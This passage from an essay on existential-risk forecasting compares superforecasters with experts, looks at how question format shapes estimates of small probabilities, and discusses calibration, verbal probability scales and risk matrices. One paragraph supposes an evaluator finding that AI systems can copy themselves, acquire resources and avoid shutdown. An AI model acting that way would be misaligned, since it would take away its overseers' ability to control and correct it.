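Ord also ranks the hazards differently from the superforecasters. He puts engineered pathogens well above nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters put them below. His figure for nuclear weapons is close to theirs, but his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times as high. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters think it is about five times as dangerous. The table therefore doesn't support Hadshar's statement that the two agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and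 natural risks.

The disagreement had less effect on how the groups would allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' final answer put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have favoured AI in the earlier questions because they thought work on AI risk was underfunded in 2022, which is a separate judgement from how likely the risk was.

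### Months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. The prospect of embarrassment restrains forecasters less when nobody will score their forecasts for decades. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they also overestimated how worried others were.

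People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave extinction from AI a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts gave it 0.24%. Hadshar notes that this might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but that superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

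The quality of the discussion may explain some of the stalemate. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He also thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

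Astral Codex Ten points out that the two groups mostly agreed when they had a record to extrapolate from. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They diverged on events that had never happened and so had no base rate, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. The tournament is therefore good evidence that both groups could use a base rate.

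Rosenberg and colleagues then ran a smaller study on a single subject, the risk of an AI catastrophe. It had 22 participants, divided into sceptical and concerned forecasters, and the two groups' median probabilities began 250-fold apart. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly understood each other's arguments by the end, but their forecasts still converged very little (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

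The team had hoped that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 could show who was right. The team asked participants how much various events would change their minds, then calculated how much each event could be expected to narrow the gap between the groups. The gap was more than 20 percentage points, and the most effective event was expected to close only about one of them.

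One of these events was an independent evaluator such as METR concluding that the leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By Bayes' theorem, someone with these figures gives the finding only a 10% chance of appearing by 2030 even if an AI catastrophe is coming by 2100:

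$$P(\text{finding}\mid\text{catastrophe})=\frac{0.01\times0.01}{0.001}=0.1$$

The sceptics thought there was a 99% chance that 2030 would pass without the finding. If it did, this person's probability would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, even though the finding itself would be strong evidence.

The groups agreed more than they had expected on other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group 40%. "Very bad" covered more than extinction, which may explain some of the agreement. But much of the dispute seems to be about whether the danger will come this century. A ranking of the risks for 2100 would not have revealed this, nor would the fact that both groups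 call AI dangerous.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed members of the public. People who estimated extinction risk as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave figures about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version also came with examples of very rare events, so the format may not be the only cause. People answering in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest natural answer, while people who see odds may think of rare events such as winning a lottery or being struck by lightning.

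A millionfold change far exceeds the 250-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned forecasters. If experts were even slightly prone to the same effect, the question's format could shift their estimates more than many arguments would. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had settled views and the superforecasters had more practice with probabilities. That expectation is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could change estimates by a factor of ten or a hundred.

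In the interview, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, because most studies use questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%. Seven of 163 participants gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly 0, and ten of 161 did the same for nuclear weapons, though some may have rounded down. Taken literally, a probability of zero means that no evidence could ever raise it, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

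These results are probably the best evidence for withholding numbers, but they do not show that rankings do better, because the order of the hazards might also change with the format. An easy experiment would be to ask the same people about several hazards in both formats and see whether the order changes.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by the summer of 2025. These questions covered topics such as AI test scores, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

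Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred:

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

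All four results reflect the same fast progress in AI, so they are not independent. If they were, multiplying these figures would make the experts' forecasts about 65 times as successful as the superforecasters'. A fairer ratio is probably closer to that for a single test, between 2 and 4. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about how fast AI will improve.

It does not follow that the experts are right about the danger. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When a survey after the tournament asked them to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, they gave human extinction a 1% chance. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The two questions are not quite comparable, because the second covered extinction from any cause. Even if the superforecasters accepted a much faster timetable, most of the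 gap between the groups would remain.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general habit of expecting their own subject to move quickly.

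Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and members of the public did much worse. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, though not the trend method.

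The Forecasting Research Institute also found that correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The best short-term forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The study could have missed a link, because it had only 38 questions and the participants differed little in accuracy. For now, though, nobody can defend 0.38% or 3% by citing the track records of the people who chose it.

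The institute has since asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI systems will beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the systems' accuracy with that of superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, quotes the results in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters, the group that had most underestimated AI in 2022, now expected the fastest progress on this test. An AI system that passed it would be good at forecasting events in the near future, but there would be as little evidence about the accuracy of its forecasts for 2100 as there is for anyone else's.

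### The value of precise numbers

The best evidence for precise probabilities comes from geopolitics. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. Rounding the forecasts into broad categories, like those intelligence analysts describe with words such as "likely" and "very unlikely", consistently made them less accurate. The loss extended beyond extreme probabilities and questions about the next few weeks.

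Rounding the forecasts made them less accurate, so the forecasters' choice between, say, 60% and 70% contained real information. This is strong evidence against the view that every numerical forecast about politics is just a guess.

But nearly all those questions had answers within about a year, and forecasters could learn from the results. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' success fell significantly when they had to predict more than 12 months ahead. The Brier score, which averages squared errors, is also a poor measure of precision at very low probabilities. If the best forecast is 40%, rounding it to 50% worsens the score by 0.02 points on average. Rounding 0.1% up to 1% worsens it by about 0.00016 points, less than a hundredth as much, even though 1% is ten times too high.

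That tenfold error could matter a great deal for a catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a $10 billion precaution that removed a thousandth of the risk was worth buying only if the probability of catastrophe was above 0.125%. Someone who rounded 0.1% up to 1% would buy it by mistake. Precision is therefore most valuable for decisions about probabilities this small, where Friedman's results provide the least evidence on whether anyone can achieve it.

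Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

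This is encouraging for some long-range forecasts because it shows that expertise can still help after decades. It also suggests testing a new field by checking whether its specialists beat outsiders on shorter-term questions. AI specialists did so on the four tests above. But Tetlock's forecasters could start from base rates, because countries had acquired nuclear weapons and moved borders many times before 1988, and nobody can do that for the loss-of-control claim.

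### Words and coloured grids

Someone who distrusts precise numbers may prefer to express probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability terms fixed numerical meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. The IPCC also reports its authors' confidence in a finding separately, much as Lohn would separate the evidence from the probability.

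Readers do not follow these definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed volunteers sentences from a panel report and asked what probabilities the words meant. Their answers were too close to the middle of the scale, with "very likely" read as less likely than the panel intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Answers also varied widely, partly with people's views on climate change. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words, and a later study in 24 countries confirmed this.

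For catastrophic risks, this tendency would make "very unlikely" sound more alarming than its author intended. The words are also too coarse to show which risks are more likely than others. The superforecasters' extinction estimates for single hazards ranged from 0.38% for AI to 0.0018% for natural pathogens, and all of them would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

Numerical ranges can also mislead. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Policymakers may conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything about the risk and ignore it, or they may treat the middle of the range as a prediction. Rowe and Beard think a high upper limit is itself a reason to pay more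 attention.

Risk matrices put words for likelihood and severity into a grid. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

The simplest matrix divides likelihood and severity at 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1. It rates a hazard "low" if both are below 0.5, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise. Consider these two hazards:

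| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.14 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.10 | medium | 0.065 |

B gets the higher rating but has less than half of A's expected loss. Likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for both. Among all hazards with that sum, every "medium" one has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. A manager would therefore do better by tossing a coin than by following the ratings, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

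The problem arises when more likely hazards do less harm, which is common among disasters. Cox's result counts against the view that adding a severity category to a plausibility ranking is enough to set priorities. It does not count against the ranking itself, which orders hypotheses by likelihood alone.

### What would show that people can only rank

Calibration and discrimination are separate skills. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster could discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, which is what we would expect if people can order risks but cannot quantify them.

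Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 1,000 possible disasters and 1% to each of another 1,000. Over the following decades, ten disasters in the first group happen and one in the second. The forecaster's probabilities are ten times too high, but the order is right, since disasters in the first group happen ten times as often. If one disaster that happened and one that did not are picked at random, the chance that the forecaster rated the one that happened higher is about 0.71, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

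Dividing all of the forecaster's probabilities by ten would fix the calibration without changing the order. But anyone who wants to use only rankings has a problem, because a record long enough to prove that the order is reliable would also show how often events in each group happen, and so provide the missing numbers.

A ranking would keep its advantage only if the order carried over to new cases and the frequencies did not, as can happen when a nurse moves to a hospital with much sicker patients. She may still be good at judging which of them needs a doctor first, although the death rates she learned in her old job no longer apply. A follower of Pólya could argue that forecasters are in a similar position when they turn from ordinary accidents to AI, but would need evidence, because skill at ordering familiar risks might not carry over either.

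Nobody appears to have tested this for unprecedented catastrophes. Tetlock's long-range forecasts come closest, but they concern events with many precedents. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some on AI's economic effects and on deadly epidemics. Researchers could then measure discrimination and calibration separately over eight years, though few of the answers will concern anything as rare as a catastrophe.

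The forecasts for 2100 are even less likely to settle the matter. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 2.13% chance of one caused by AI. If both figures are right and the two events are independent, there is a 94% chance that neither will happen, which would leave the ranking untested. If only one happened, that would be weak evidence about the order. Testing a ranking of rare events takes many events, just as testing their probabilities does.

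Researchers can still test forecasts of smaller disasters that might precede larger ones. They could ask forecasters to rank, and assign probabilities to, a long list of events such as failures of particular AI safeguards, escapes of dangerous viruses from laboratories and false alarms in nuclear warning systems. If the rankings proved reliable for hazards the forecasters had never been scored on, but the probabilities were badly wrong, that would support ranking without numbers. If both were wrong, that would support withholding the ranking too.
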